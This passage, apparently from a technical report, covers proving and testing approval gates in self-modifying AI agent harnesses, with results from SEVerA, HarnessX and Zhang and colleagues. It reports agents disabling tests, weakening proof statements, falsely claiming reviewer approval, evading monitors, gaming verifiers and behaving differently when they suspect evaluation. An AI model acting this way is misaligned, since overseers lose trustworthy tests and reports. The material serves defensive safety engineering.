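Suppose the model first proposes a refund without a lookup. The check fails, the next prompt includes the error, and the model may then propose the lookup. If it keeps proposing forbidden calls, the fallback transfers the customer to a human agent. Dafny can prove that the fallback complies with the policy because the user has supplied an axiom stating that such a transfer always does.

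Suppose the planner tries to save time by adding a path that returns the model's refund call without passing it through the wrapper. Dafny has no guarantee about the list of calls on that path, so it cannot prove the postcondition and rejects the program, even if no test customer ever triggers the new path.

A rule for payments could have the same form, with an approval for the same payee and amount in place of the lookup. That would enforce binding but not single use, because `before` requires only that an earlier approval exists. Two identical payments could therefore rely on the same approval. To prevent this, the rule would also need to check that no earlier payment had used the approval.

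### Results and cost

Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The underlying model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| System | Retail tasks passed | Retail violations | Airline tasks passed | Airline violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
| Agent-C | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without contracts | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
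| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

The proof already implies that there will be no violations, since the same checker defines a violation and filters the agent's output, so finding none mainly shows that the implementation works. More surprisingly, SEVerA performed better with contracts. It passed 20 of the 38 airline tasks, compared with 17 without contracts and 15 for Agent-C, although 38 tasks is a small sample. Without contracts, the planner was also never given the policy, so part of the gain may come from knowing the rules rather than having to obey them.

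The benefit of contracts is clearer on HumanEvalDafny, another of the benchmarks. The agent receives a Dafny program and must add annotations that let the verifier accept it, without changing the program itself. Without contracts, 88.9% of programs passed the verifier, but the agent had altered some of them, and only 84.8% were both verified and unaltered. A contract forbidding alterations raised that second figure to 97.0%, compared with 86.9% for the best earlier system. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received no extra training. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the gain to the contracts ruling out shortcuts, which left the planner to search for programs that did the task.

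On HumanEvalDafny, SEVerA took 18.2 seconds per program, compared with 9.8 for the model alone, and used more than three times as many tokens. On the airline tasks, it was faster than Agent-C but used 58% more tokens than the model alone. The fallback was used in 21.6% of airline tasks and 15.6% of retail tasks, so a company using the system would need enough staff to help those customers.

An agent that transferred every customer would also satisfy the contract. The task score measures whether the agent does permitted work, but only on the examples the score covers.

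### What the proof takes for granted

Dafny's proof relies on parts that it does not check.

| Part | Who supplies it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and policy rules for the whole agent | User | Dafny proves the wrong thing |
| Axioms and contracts for tools | User | Dafny may accept a program that breaks the rules |
| Policy checker | User | The agent may return forbidden calls |
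| Contracts for single model calls, and fallbacks | Planner | Dafny rejects the program, or it performs badly |
| Translator from Dafny to Python | Dafny's developers | The code that runs may differ from the code that Dafny checked |

The planner can safely write the contracts for single model calls because the contract for the whole agent must be proved from them, and that proof fails if one is too weak. A false axiom is more dangerous. For example, if the company's policy forbade transfers outside office hours, the axiom about transfers would be false, but Dafny would still accept a fallback that broke the policy.

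The proof also covers only the list of tool calls. If the refund tool retried after a timeout and paid twice, the agent program would still satisfy its contract. A gateway that enforces single use could stop the second payment, so a proof about the harness complements enforcement outside it. The refund rule also requires a successful lookup by email address, but anyone who knows the customer's email address can trigger one. Dafny can prove that the lookup happened before the refund, but not that the person requesting the refund is the customer.

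Most existing harnesses could not go through this process as they are. SEVerA's form of Dafny has four basic data types, plus arrays, loops and conditions, whereas coding harnesses are large programs in general-purpose languages. A developer could still put the code that sends tool calls in a small component and prove that component correct.

### Choosing what to prove

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI has greatly reduced that labour, even for difficult software.

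In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code the 4,257 lemmas in the core modules of Iris, a framework for proving that concurrent programs are correct. The agent proved all of them without human help. A proof checker returned the errors in each attempt, and the agent could try each lemma up to thirty times.

The researchers had to protect the statements from the agent as well as check its proofs. Their harness blocks edits that mark an unfinished proof as finished or add an axiom that assumes the goal. It also checks that the agent has not dropped or altered a lemma. An agent that must prove "no payment runs without approval" could take the same shortcuts, and the easiest might be to weaken the statement to "no payment above $10,000 runs without approval".

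Even a statement that nobody has tampered with may be too narrow. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. They criticize OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which an AI agent writes proofs about open-source libraries. The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, but a proof checker verifies them, so almost none of that needs human review. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses (unrelated to agent harnesses), which are small test programs that feed a library random data. For each fuzz harness, the agent proves that it never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes.

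Lim and colleagues give the example of a test program that opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof correctly shows that this program never crashes on any input, but it covers only one way of using the library, which has a bug that appears on the second read. If the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

In the same way, a proof could miss the edit that paid two invoices under one approval. When only one invoice is waiting, the edited loop correctly requests approval and makes one payment. A theorem about a harness that handles one invoice would therefore still hold after the edit, for every amount and payee. The theorem needs to cover any number of payments, with approvals, withdrawals and retries in any order.

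Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can turn their input into any legal sequence of calls to a library, so a proof about the test program covers every program that uses the library correctly. An AI agent extracts the rules for legal use from the library's code and documentation. The researchers checked the resulting test programs by hand and released them for 29 libraries as open challenges. Proving things about these programs is harder because the proof must handle sequences of any length and information that persists between calls. The same difficulty arises with an approval system, because whether a payment is allowed depends on every earlier use of its approval.

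The contract, the axioms and the script that runs the verifier all belong in the trusted base, because an editor that can rewrite any of them can obtain a valid proof of something useless. When the editor proposes a new contract, a solver may be able to show that it implies the old one, much as Cedar's comparison tool does for policies. If the new contract does not imply the old one, it permits something the old one ruled out, and a person should decide whether to allow it.

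## Regression tests for approval gates

Few developers can prove a whole harness correct, but any of them can test it again after each edit. Regression tests cover only the cases that people or programs come up with, so the choice of cases matters a great deal. Self-editing systems already run many tests, but nearly all of these measure task performance. A test suite for approvals must determine which protected effects the edited harness produces and whether a person approved each one.

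To test the accounts agent that pays invoices, the developer connects its harness to three stand-ins that the test suite controls: a bank, a person who approves payments, and a clock. The stand-in bank keeps its own list of payments, and the suite checks the result of each payment test against that list instead of the harness's log. Zhang and colleagues likewise measured safety through "independent hidden effects" in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*.

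### Two tests for each invariant

Each of the six invariants needs one request that the system must refuse and a similar one that it must carry out.

| Invariant | Must refuse | Must carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A payment while the suite has set the gate to refuse everything | The same payment while the gate accepts it |
| Binding | $150 to the printer, when the person approved $120 | $120 to the printer, with the arguments in a different order |
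| Freshness | A payment at 15:01 under an approval that expires at 15:00 | A payment at 15:00 under the same approval |
| Single use | A retry of a payment that has already gone through | A second invoice for the same amount, with its own approval |
| Recording | An approved payment while the log cannot accept entries | The same payment while the log works |
| Guarded change | An edit to the gate that only the editor has approved | An edit to the gate that the administrator has approved |

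For guarded change, the suite computes a fingerprint of the gate's files from outside the harness to see which version is in force.

The two tests in each row should differ as little as possible. If the refused payment went to an unknown payee and the accepted one to a known payee, the refusal might have nothing to do with the approval. The tests in the last column also guard against a broken setup. If the stand-in bank were unreachable, it would record no payments, and every test that expects a refused payment would pass.

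The suite should also check that a refused action stays refused. An edited harness might queue a payment, report it as refused, and send it an hour later. After each refusal, the suite should move the clock forward, restart the harness, and read the bank's list of payments again.

### Every tool that can cause the effect

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), Markus Eisele describes a gap in tool coverage. He wanted a coding agent to change Java source files but leave the application's configuration alone, so he attached a small checking program to the tool that writes files. The agent made two edits with a separate patch-applying tool, so neither went through the check. Both edits were permitted and nothing went wrong. Eisele found the gap only by reading the tool calls afterwards.

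Eisele then extended the check to four editing tools, and it blocked an edit that the policy allowed. The check looked for the tool's arguments under a name that the harness didn't use. A suite with only refusal tests would have counted the blocked edit as a success. The repaired check still didn't cover shell commands, and Eisele also had to resolve symbolic links before checking each path. A test for symbolic links should compare the protected file before and after the run, whatever path the tool reported.

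The suite should therefore run the tests for each effect on every tool that can cause it. If four tools can make a payment, the five pairs of payment tests become 40 tests. The suite has to take its list of tools from the edited harness, because an edit may have added one. A new tool may also have the wrong label, or none. The suite can check for this by setting the gate to refuse everything, running the tool with a range of inputs, and seeing whether any stand-in service records an effect. This would probably have caught the calendar tool that sent twenty invitations without approval. Nobody can list every shell command, so for the shell the suite should check that a sandboxed process cannot reach the bank.

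### Sequences that nobody wrote

Faults in approval code often appear only when events happen in an unusual order, for example when an approval is withdrawn halfway through a batch. To test for these faults, the developer lists the possible events, such as a request, an approval, a withdrawal of approval, a payment attempt, a retry, a restart, a changed invoice and an hour passing. A program then combines them into different sequences and runs each one on the real harness code.

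A second, much simpler program reads the same sequence and uses the six invariants to determine which payments are forbidden and which are required. The test fails if the bank's list contains a forbidden payment or lacks a required one. When a long sequence fails, the generator removes events one at a time for as long as the failure persists, which often leaves a sequence short enough for a person to read.

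Eight kinds of event give 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences of length six, which the suite could run in under five minutes at a millisecond each. Running every sequence of length ten would take about 12 days, so the generator has to sample longer sequences. It should place many of the withdrawals shortly after approvals, because a withdrawal placed at random will seldom fall where it could expose a fault.

One of these sequences would show the batch-payment harness still paying after the person withdraws approval. TLC can find that sequence only in a model, whereas the generated test runs on the edited code. The narrowest case is a withdrawal after the gate allows a payment but before the system sends it. To test this, the suite also needs a way to pause the system between those two steps.

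### Weakening the gate on purpose

Mutation testing can reveal whether a suite that always passes is testing very little. The tester copies the harness, removes or weakens one part of the gate in the copy, and runs the suite. At least one test should fail. If none does, the suite probably has a gap. The copy must have access only to the stand-ins, because its gate is deliberately broken.

Applied to the twelve tests in the table, six such changes would give these results:

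| Change to the copy | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| One tool no longer calls the gate | Yes, mediation, if the suite covers that tool |
| The gate compares payees but not amounts | Yes, binding |
| The gate compares amounts but not payees | No |
| The gate checks expiry when the prompt appears instead of at payment | Yes, freshness |
| The gate marks an approval as used only after the bank confirms the payment | No |
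| The harness writes the log entry after the payment | Yes, recording |

The tests miss the third change because both binding tests pay the printer. Adding a test that sends $120 to somebody else would fix this. The tests miss the fifth change because the stand-in bank confirms at once, so the gate marks the approval before the retry arrives. Catching it requires a test in which the bank accepts the payment but delays its confirmation, and the harness retries in the meantime. Both gaps were easy to overlook when reading the table of tests.

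Tests sometimes miss a change because it doesn't affect the outcome. If a gateway outside the harness also checks the payee, removing the harness's check won't let a wrong payment through. The tester then has to decide whether the harness's check is redundant or a useful second defence. If it is a second defence, it needs its own tests with the gateway's check turned off.

The tester should check the tests against weakened copies of the harness again after edits that reorganize the code. If an edit renames the payment tool, a refusal test that still calls the old name will pass because the call fails, but it will no longer test the gate. Software can generate many of the weakened copies automatically, for instance by removing each call to the gate in turn. A model can write subtler ones, much as GPT 5.6 Sol planted tampering to test the auditors that read edits.

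### Tests that run the model

None of the tests so far needs a language model. The suite feeds the harness fixed tool calls and controls the clock, so the same code should give the same result every time, and one run per case is enough for each version. These tests take little enough compute to run in full after every edit. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues ran 12-generation experiments and expanded routine validation to the full public suite only at generation 4. On tasks about consent, safety fell at first and recovered after the expansion, though the strength of the recovery depended on which version the editor worked from.

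Other faults appear only when the model runs. An edit to the system prompt might lead the model to describe a payment misleadingly, look for another tool after a refusal, or give up on work that the user has approved. The model's behavior may vary between runs, as may the answers of any classifier model that reviews its actions, so one clean run is weak evidence that the next will pass.

Suppose each run fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

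(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Thirty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out only those above about 1%. At a 1% rate, a company that makes 2,000 payments a month would have 20 failures a month. A harness that fails once in 200 runs still has a 22% chance of passing 300 without a failure (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs.

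The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Passing one invoice test 300 times is weak evidence about other invoices. A self-improvement loop also makes the bound unreliable because it tests many versions and keeps those that pass. Suppose the editor proposes 50 versions, each failing 1% of the time. Each has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs in a row, so the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. The developer should run the selected version again on fresh cases and calculate the bound from those runs alone.

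If a company can't tolerate even one unapproved payment in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean runs for each version. Enforcing the rule in code, where the model's behaviour can't affect the outcome, is usually more practical. The model tests can then cover whatever code cannot decide.

### Models that recognize tests

Models often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the 3/*n* bound is misleading because it describes only the model's behaviour under test.

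It is hard to predict whether a test will overstate or understate how safely an agent behaves in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar production situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

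peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a case where a test would look too good. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, used one environment, and is tentative by its author's own account. It may still be compatible with the OpenAI result, since the added line hints at what the benchmark measures. For approval tests, both results are a reason to use tasks that look like ordinary work and never to mention approvals as the subject of the test.

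Tests of gate code avoid this problem because no model is present to recognize them. However, an editor could write code that behaves differently when it detects the stand-in bank, so the stand-ins should have the same addresses, formats and credential types as the real services. The harness should also receive no setting that marks a run as a test.

### Keeping the suite from the editor

Some models cheat often when a shortcut is available. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, includes 25 scenarios that measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, the average cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An editor with write access to the test suite could cheat especially easily by deleting the test that its edit fails.

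Agents have done something close to this in real work. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2%, and of misrepresenting success in another 2% or so. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had given their approval. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. A 2% rate is low for a single session, but a loop that runs 80 rounds gives an editor many opportunities to misbehave in these ways.

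The tests, the stand-ins, the expected results and the program that runs the suite all belong in the trusted base. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends making the evaluator and logs read-only at the operating-system level, which blocks direct tampering whatever the editor intends. The editor may propose a new test, but a person should approve any change that removes or relaxes an old one.

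Even when tests are read-only, an editor that can read them can write code that passes only those cases. *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, describes a system that evolves harnesses over up to 15 rounds. One of its edits raised accuracy on GAIA, a set of research questions, from 74.8% to 79.6%. The edit fixed a real retrieval problem, but some of the newly solved tasks passed only because it exploited regularities in the format that the verifier accepted. The system detected this two rounds later and restricted the tool involved. HarnessX had no held-out tasks, so it measured all its gains on the same tasks that guided the edits.

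An approval test suite should include some tests that the editor never sees. These should differ from the visible tests in more than the payment amounts, for example by reaching the payment through another tool, withdrawing an approval at another moment, or restarting the harness between approval and payment. When a hidden test fails, the developer can tell the editor which invariant the edit broke without showing it the test. Each report still reveals a little about the hidden tests, and after many rounds the editor may have adapted to them. The developer should therefore keep a further set for occasional use and replace tests as they become less informative.

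### An admission rule in practice

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a system that decides which of an agent's changes to itself may last. After a failure, the agent writes itself a new behavioural rule in plain language. A program that the agent cannot edit then replays up to three sessions with that kind of failure and up to two "protected" sessions, which had scored well on at least one measure. All scores run from 0 to 1. The program keeps the new rule if it meets two conditions:

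- The score that the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session.
- No score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

Across 16 runs on three benchmarks, the program rejected 383 proposals after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved their target but damaged something that used to work. The other 172 had not improved their target enough. A system that tested only the target would have kept all 211. More proposals were probably harmful, because two protected sessions can reveal only a small part of what a rule changes.

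The program couldn't replay sessions on Terminal-Bench, so it checked the next three sessions for the original failure and had no protected sessions to compare. It rejected no proposals in those four runs. The proposals may have been better on that benchmark, but without protected cases, the test could not detect damage elsewhere.

The scores measured task performance, such as whether the agent finished the task and called its tools correctly. The experiment did not test permissions, so the 55% figure doesn't show how often an edit would weaken an approval. Tayebati and colleagues note that permission signals could go through the same system. The second threshold would then have to change, because a tolerance of 0.05 is reasonable for a noisy task score but could let through a harness that skips the approval for 4% of payments. In a deterministic test of the gate, a single unapproved payment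 should be enough to reject the edit.

Their judge models also made mistakes. During development, they penalized the agent for using the system's own harmless tools, and they blamed those tools in 14% of the sampled explanations. Clearer instructions reduced this to 0.17%. A test can check a stand-in bank's list of payments without a judge model to interpret it.

### Damage that builds up

Edits that pass separately can still do harm together. On one benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, the self-healing agent began 0.017 points ahead of the unmodified agent and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the admission test. The system also had a guard that replayed stored cases under all the active rules, but it checked for drops of at least 0.05 in individual cases. The decline was smaller and spread across many tasks, including some the guard had not stored.

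The damage in *HarnessX* was larger. In a telecom customer-service test, the system added a "reminder" to the agent's instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The model reviewing the sixth reminder flagged that all five previous edits had been of the same kind but approved it anyway, and compliance fell to 80.7%. It recovered two rounds later, after the system replaced the reminders with a structural change.

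HarnessX was supposed to reject any edit that broke a task it had already solved. But it gave the agent two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. If an edit lowers the chance of success on one attempt from 90% to 70%, the failure rate per attempt triples, but the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds falls only from 99% to 91%, so the check will usually miss the regression. The paper attributes the telecom regression to this weakness, although it explains the slow build-up better than the final 14-point drop. On GAIA, a harness for GPT-5.4 fell from a peak of 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% at the end, again through regressions too small to detect individually.

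An approval test should pass only if the harness requests approval on every attempt. If the harness requests approval on the first attempt but skips it on the second, the test has failed.

Two edits can also break an invariant that neither breaks alone. Suppose the payment tool marks each approval as used and rejects any attempt to reuse it. One edit makes the gate cache its answers for five minutes, which is safe by itself because the payment tool still rejects a second payment. Another edit moves the used-approval check from the payment tool into the gate's lookup, which is also safe by itself. With both edits, the gate answers a retry from the cache and skips the lookup, so the harness pays twice.

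*Self-Harness* tests the edits in a round separately and merges all that pass, so these two edits could end up in the same version. A developer should test each edit alone to learn which one caused a fault, then run the whole suite again on the merged version before it goes live. HarnessX avoided the decline on GAIA by keeping several harness variants and sending each task to the one with the best record. That raised the final score to 87.4%, but if those variants could make payments, each would need to pass the whole approval suite.

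As with policy comparisons, the standard must stay fixed. If each version is accepted when it scores less than 0.05 below the previous one, ten edits that each lower the score by 0.04 can take it from 1.0 to 0.6 without a rejection. The tests' expected results should come from the safety contract, and the developer should periodically compare the current version with the founder, the first version in the line.

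## Choosing what runs when an edit fails its tests

A version can fail its tests and still run. A self-improvement loop can detect a broken approval gate and have a correct version available without running it. Zhang and colleagues designed the experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* to distinguish between detecting the fault, having a correct version and running that version. They had language models rewrite small programs that need permission to act. In every round, they recorded which versions passed the tests, which one ran, and which one the model edited next.

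### The testbed and the keep rule

The programs handle four kinds of permission:

| Task | What the program may do |
|---|---|
| Session authorization | Return a record only while the session has permission to see it |
| File containment | Write a file only if its real location, after following any links, is inside an allowed folder |
| Tool approval | Use a tool only within an approval's amount, number of uses and time limit |
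| User consent | Act only under an agreement from a simulated user that still applies |

Each test mixes requests with permission changes, such as a revocation between two requests. The simulated service, rather than the program, evaluates and records every effect. To be fully correct, a program must also complete the permitted work.

Every history begins with a correct founder. The editors were five fixed models: Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each call to the service has a price. Most editors were told to lower the total cost while keeping the full safety contract, and none was told to weaken authorization.

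In round *t*, the editor revises a parent version and produces two proposals, *u* and *v*. They compete with the incumbent, *w*ₜ₋₁. The eligible versions are

*A*ₜ = {*x* ∈ {*w*ₜ₋₁, *u*, *v*} : *x* passes the tests in round *t*},

and the "keep rule" selects what runs next:

- If *A*ₜ is not empty, *w*ₜ is the best version in it, which usually means the cheapest.
- If *A*ₜ is empty, *w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁.

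Keeping the old version when *A*ₜ is empty is less cautious than it sounds. *A*ₜ can be empty only if the old version has failed too, so the rule keeps running a version that has just failed its tests.

### A cached permission goes stale

Suppose an agent pays invoices with a token that a manager issued. Before every payment, the founder checks with the service that the token still has permission. In one experiment, a check like this used 12 units and the protected action used 1, so ten payments would use 130 units.

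An editor notices that the service's answer is nearly always the same. Its new version of the program stores the answer with the token's version number, which changes whenever someone alters the token. If the number changes, the program queries the service again. Reading the number takes 1 unit. The first payment now takes 14 units and each later one takes 2, so ten payments take 32.

This optimization is sound until the company introduces delegation. The token is then valid only while the manager who issued it is allowed to make payments. If a director withdraws that permission, the token becomes invalid, but its version number stays the same because the token itself hasn't changed.

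| Payment | Token version | Permission | Founder | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 5 | Valid | Checks and pays | Checks, stores the answer and pays |
| The second | 5 | Valid | Checks and pays | Sees version 5 and pays |
| After someone revokes the token | 6 | Revoked | Checks and refuses | Sees version 6, checks and refuses |
| After someone revokes the manager's permission instead | 5 | Revoked | Checks and refuses | Sees version 5 and pays |

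The last payment violates the freshness invariant. The edited code has not changed since it passed every test, and it would pass them all again because none of them involves delegation. Such upstream changes are an ordinary risk when many applications rely on one permission service. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Caceres and colleagues, describes the service that Google uses for hundreds of its products, including Calendar and Drive.

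Zhang and colleagues followed 72 histories in which Qwen, Sonnet or GPT optimized a program for four rounds under the full test suite. They then introduced either delegation or a rule that a resource's classification could rise above the token's clearance. After the change, 22 of GPT's 24 programs carried out at least one unauthorized action, while none of Qwen's or Sonnet's did. All 72 founder programs remained fully correct because they queried the service every time. GPT's edits were not careless in general, since its programs stayed correct in all 792 rounds of a separate experiment where the contract never changed. Its optimizations presumably relied more heavily than the other models' on an assumption that was true before the change.

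### Old scores keep a faulty version in use

When the editor revised the incumbent and the system applied the new tests, every history was safe by the next round. Archives caused problems because they store each version with the score it earned when the system first tested it, and the cached version still ranked highest by those scores.

The researchers varied whether the current tests applied to the version that the editor revises, the version that runs, or both. The table shows how many of 72 histories ended with an unsafe version running. The independent tests combine events in ways that the original suite does not.

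| What had to pass the current tests | Unsafe on the original suite | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version to edit | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version to run | 0 | 2 |
| Both versions | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the version chosen for editing did not change which version ran. When the system used the old scores, it selected an unsafe version 132 times, and in 123 of those cases a newly proposed repair had already passed the current tests. Checking the version chosen to run required about 23% more test runs.

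The same thing happened with search code from real self-improvement systems. In 48 more histories, Zhang and colleagues used the selection functions of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the whole controller of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs. The old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 22 of the 48, although every affected archive held a correct one. In one DGM history, a program from round 3 that cached permissions had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the current tests. The system still selected it at round 100, although the archive held correct versions from rounds 9 and 13.

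In a matched set of runs, the researchers rescored the whole archive at round 20 and let the search continue to round 60. In the history just described, the rescoring put the round 13 version into use before the editor made another edit.

| After 60 rounds, of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original suite | 22 | 0 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
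| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

The problem is not specific to one model. All 22 programs that failed the original suite came from GPT, but with Casbin, an open-source permission engine, the problem appeared with Sonnet instead. Selecting by old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe, while selecting by the current tests left none.

The original suite missed a fault in one of the three programs that remained unsafe after rescoring. The program stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. Suppose it has stored a yes for invoices A and B at version 5, and a change in permission moves the number to 6. When the agent pays A, the program detects the new number, checks A again and stores 6. When the agent then tries to pay B, the stored number matches, so the program reuses B's old yes. Only a test that alternates between the two invoices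 after the change would find this fault.

Unsafe versions can also replace safe ones. One OpenEvolve history was correct at round 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, each time because of a new edit. The independent tests detected this, but the search never received their results.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar selection problem in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, which tested agents that update their own memories and skills while trading in simulated markets. The agents generated updates that would have performed much better on unseen tasks than the ones the selection step kept. No method adapted reliably when a market rule changed. Trading profits are very different from permissions, but the weakness in selection doesn't seem limited to one testbed.

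### When every candidate fails

Testing the current versions does not prevent *A*ₜ from being empty. To study this case, Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and had GPT and Sonnet each propose two repairs per program. The incumbent and both proposals failed in 6 cases with GPT and 8 with Sonnet. In all 14, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while returning to the founder restored safety given the same proposals and test results.

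Better editors make this situation rarer. In another set of runs, full testing began in round 4, and unsafe programs still ran in 346 later rounds. Each time, the keep rule was rerunning code it had kept after all the candidates failed. Qwen accounted for 345 of these rounds and Sonnet for one. The rounds came from only nine starting points, so they are more useful for showing how the problem happens than for estimating how often. Over the whole experiment, Sonnet's programs were unsafe at some point in 39 of 66 histories, but all 66 ended correct, so a final score would not reveal the unauthorized actions along the way.

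A version of the keep rule is already in production. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that an agent can rewrite during a task. A protected component called the guardian checks each new version before it takes over, and if the check fails, the current version keeps running. By default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds. Keeping the current version is sensible if the new code won't build, but it provides no protection if the current version is the faulty one.

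*Harmony Harness* (2026), another system that evolves harnesses, gives the editor one chance to repair a candidate that fails validation. If the candidate fails again, the system restores the last valid parent. This works well when the new edit caused the fault, but if the service has changed, the parent may have become invalid too.

Control engineers have an older design, the Simplex architecture, for running software they can't fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how a monitor watches an advanced controller and switches to a simpler backup when a violation is imminent. In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Engineers have usually had to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance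 of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace that proof.

A harness has three possible fallbacks:

- **The founder.** It is simple and was correct at the start, but a new rule can invalidate it.
- **Validated rollback.** The system runs an earlier version that passes the current tests.
- **A pause.** The system takes no protected action until some version passes.

Passing an old test suite is a poor substitute for passing the current one. For each of the 72 histories with a new dependency, the researchers took the latest version that had passed the complete old suite and ran it under the new contract. Of these versions, 37 were fully correct, 20 were unsafe, and 15 made other errors, such as leaving permitted work undone.

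Pausing matters when no version in the archive is valid. In 24 other histories, the service began to require a receipt, which made every existing version wrong, including the founder. The editor found a correct version within one round in 23 of these histories and within two rounds in the other, where the keep rule ran an unsafe program for one round while the alternative rule paused. An accounts department can usually tolerate a short pause more easily than an unauthorized payment.

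### Choosing the next parent

The version that runs doesn't have to be the one the editor revises. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs written by Devstral, GLM and Qwen and gave the same models six rounds to repair them. Every run used the keep rule, so the runs differed only in which version the models edited. Editing the current code left 14 programs unsafe, while editing the original program left one.

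This is probably because the founder still contains the check that the failed version lost, so the editor doesn't have to work out what is missing. The advantage depends heavily on the editor. Qwen showed the largest difference, while Devstral repaired its programs from either starting point. GPT left none of the same 42 programs unsafe from either starting point, and Sonnet left one unsafe when it edited the current code and none when it edited the founder.

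The choice of parent affects how soon a repair arrives, and the fallback determines what runs until then. Over the six rounds, the original editors had 252 chances to run a correct program. With the keep rule, they ran one 140 times when they edited the current code and 212 times when they edited the founder. When they edited the current code but ran the founder whenever no candidate passed, they ran a correct program all 252 times.

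An editor may also make poor use of the failure it sees. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed 145 edits from the DGM's public logs, each made after the editor was shown a randomly chosen failed task. About 16 of the edits would have fixed that task if the choice of task had made no difference, and 12 did. The DGM asks for general improvements, so fixing that one task was not quite the aim, and relevant feedback did help a small model in He's experiments. Still, showing an editor the failed approval test does not guarantee that its next version will pass.

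Stored scores affect the choice of parent as well. According to He, the DGM picks a parent with probability proportional to

σ(10(*s* − 0.5)) / (1 + *c*),

where *s* is the stored score, *c* is the number of children, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A childless program with a score of 0.6 has a weight of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If a new test lowers its score to zero, the weight falls to σ(−5) ≈ 0.007. Rescoring thus makes a broken program about 109 times less likely to be the next parent but doesn't exclude it. That is acceptable as long as the program doesn't run.

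### The cost of staying correct

A loop that always returned to the founder would be safe but pointless. In their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 288 matched histories for 12 rounds across all four tasks, again with Devstral, GLM and Qwen. In the table, "Saved" means the average reduction in service cost compared with the founder.

| Rule | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Saved |
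|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version, with full tests from round 4 | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder, with full tests from round 4 | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Have the service block unauthorized actions | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from round 1 | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

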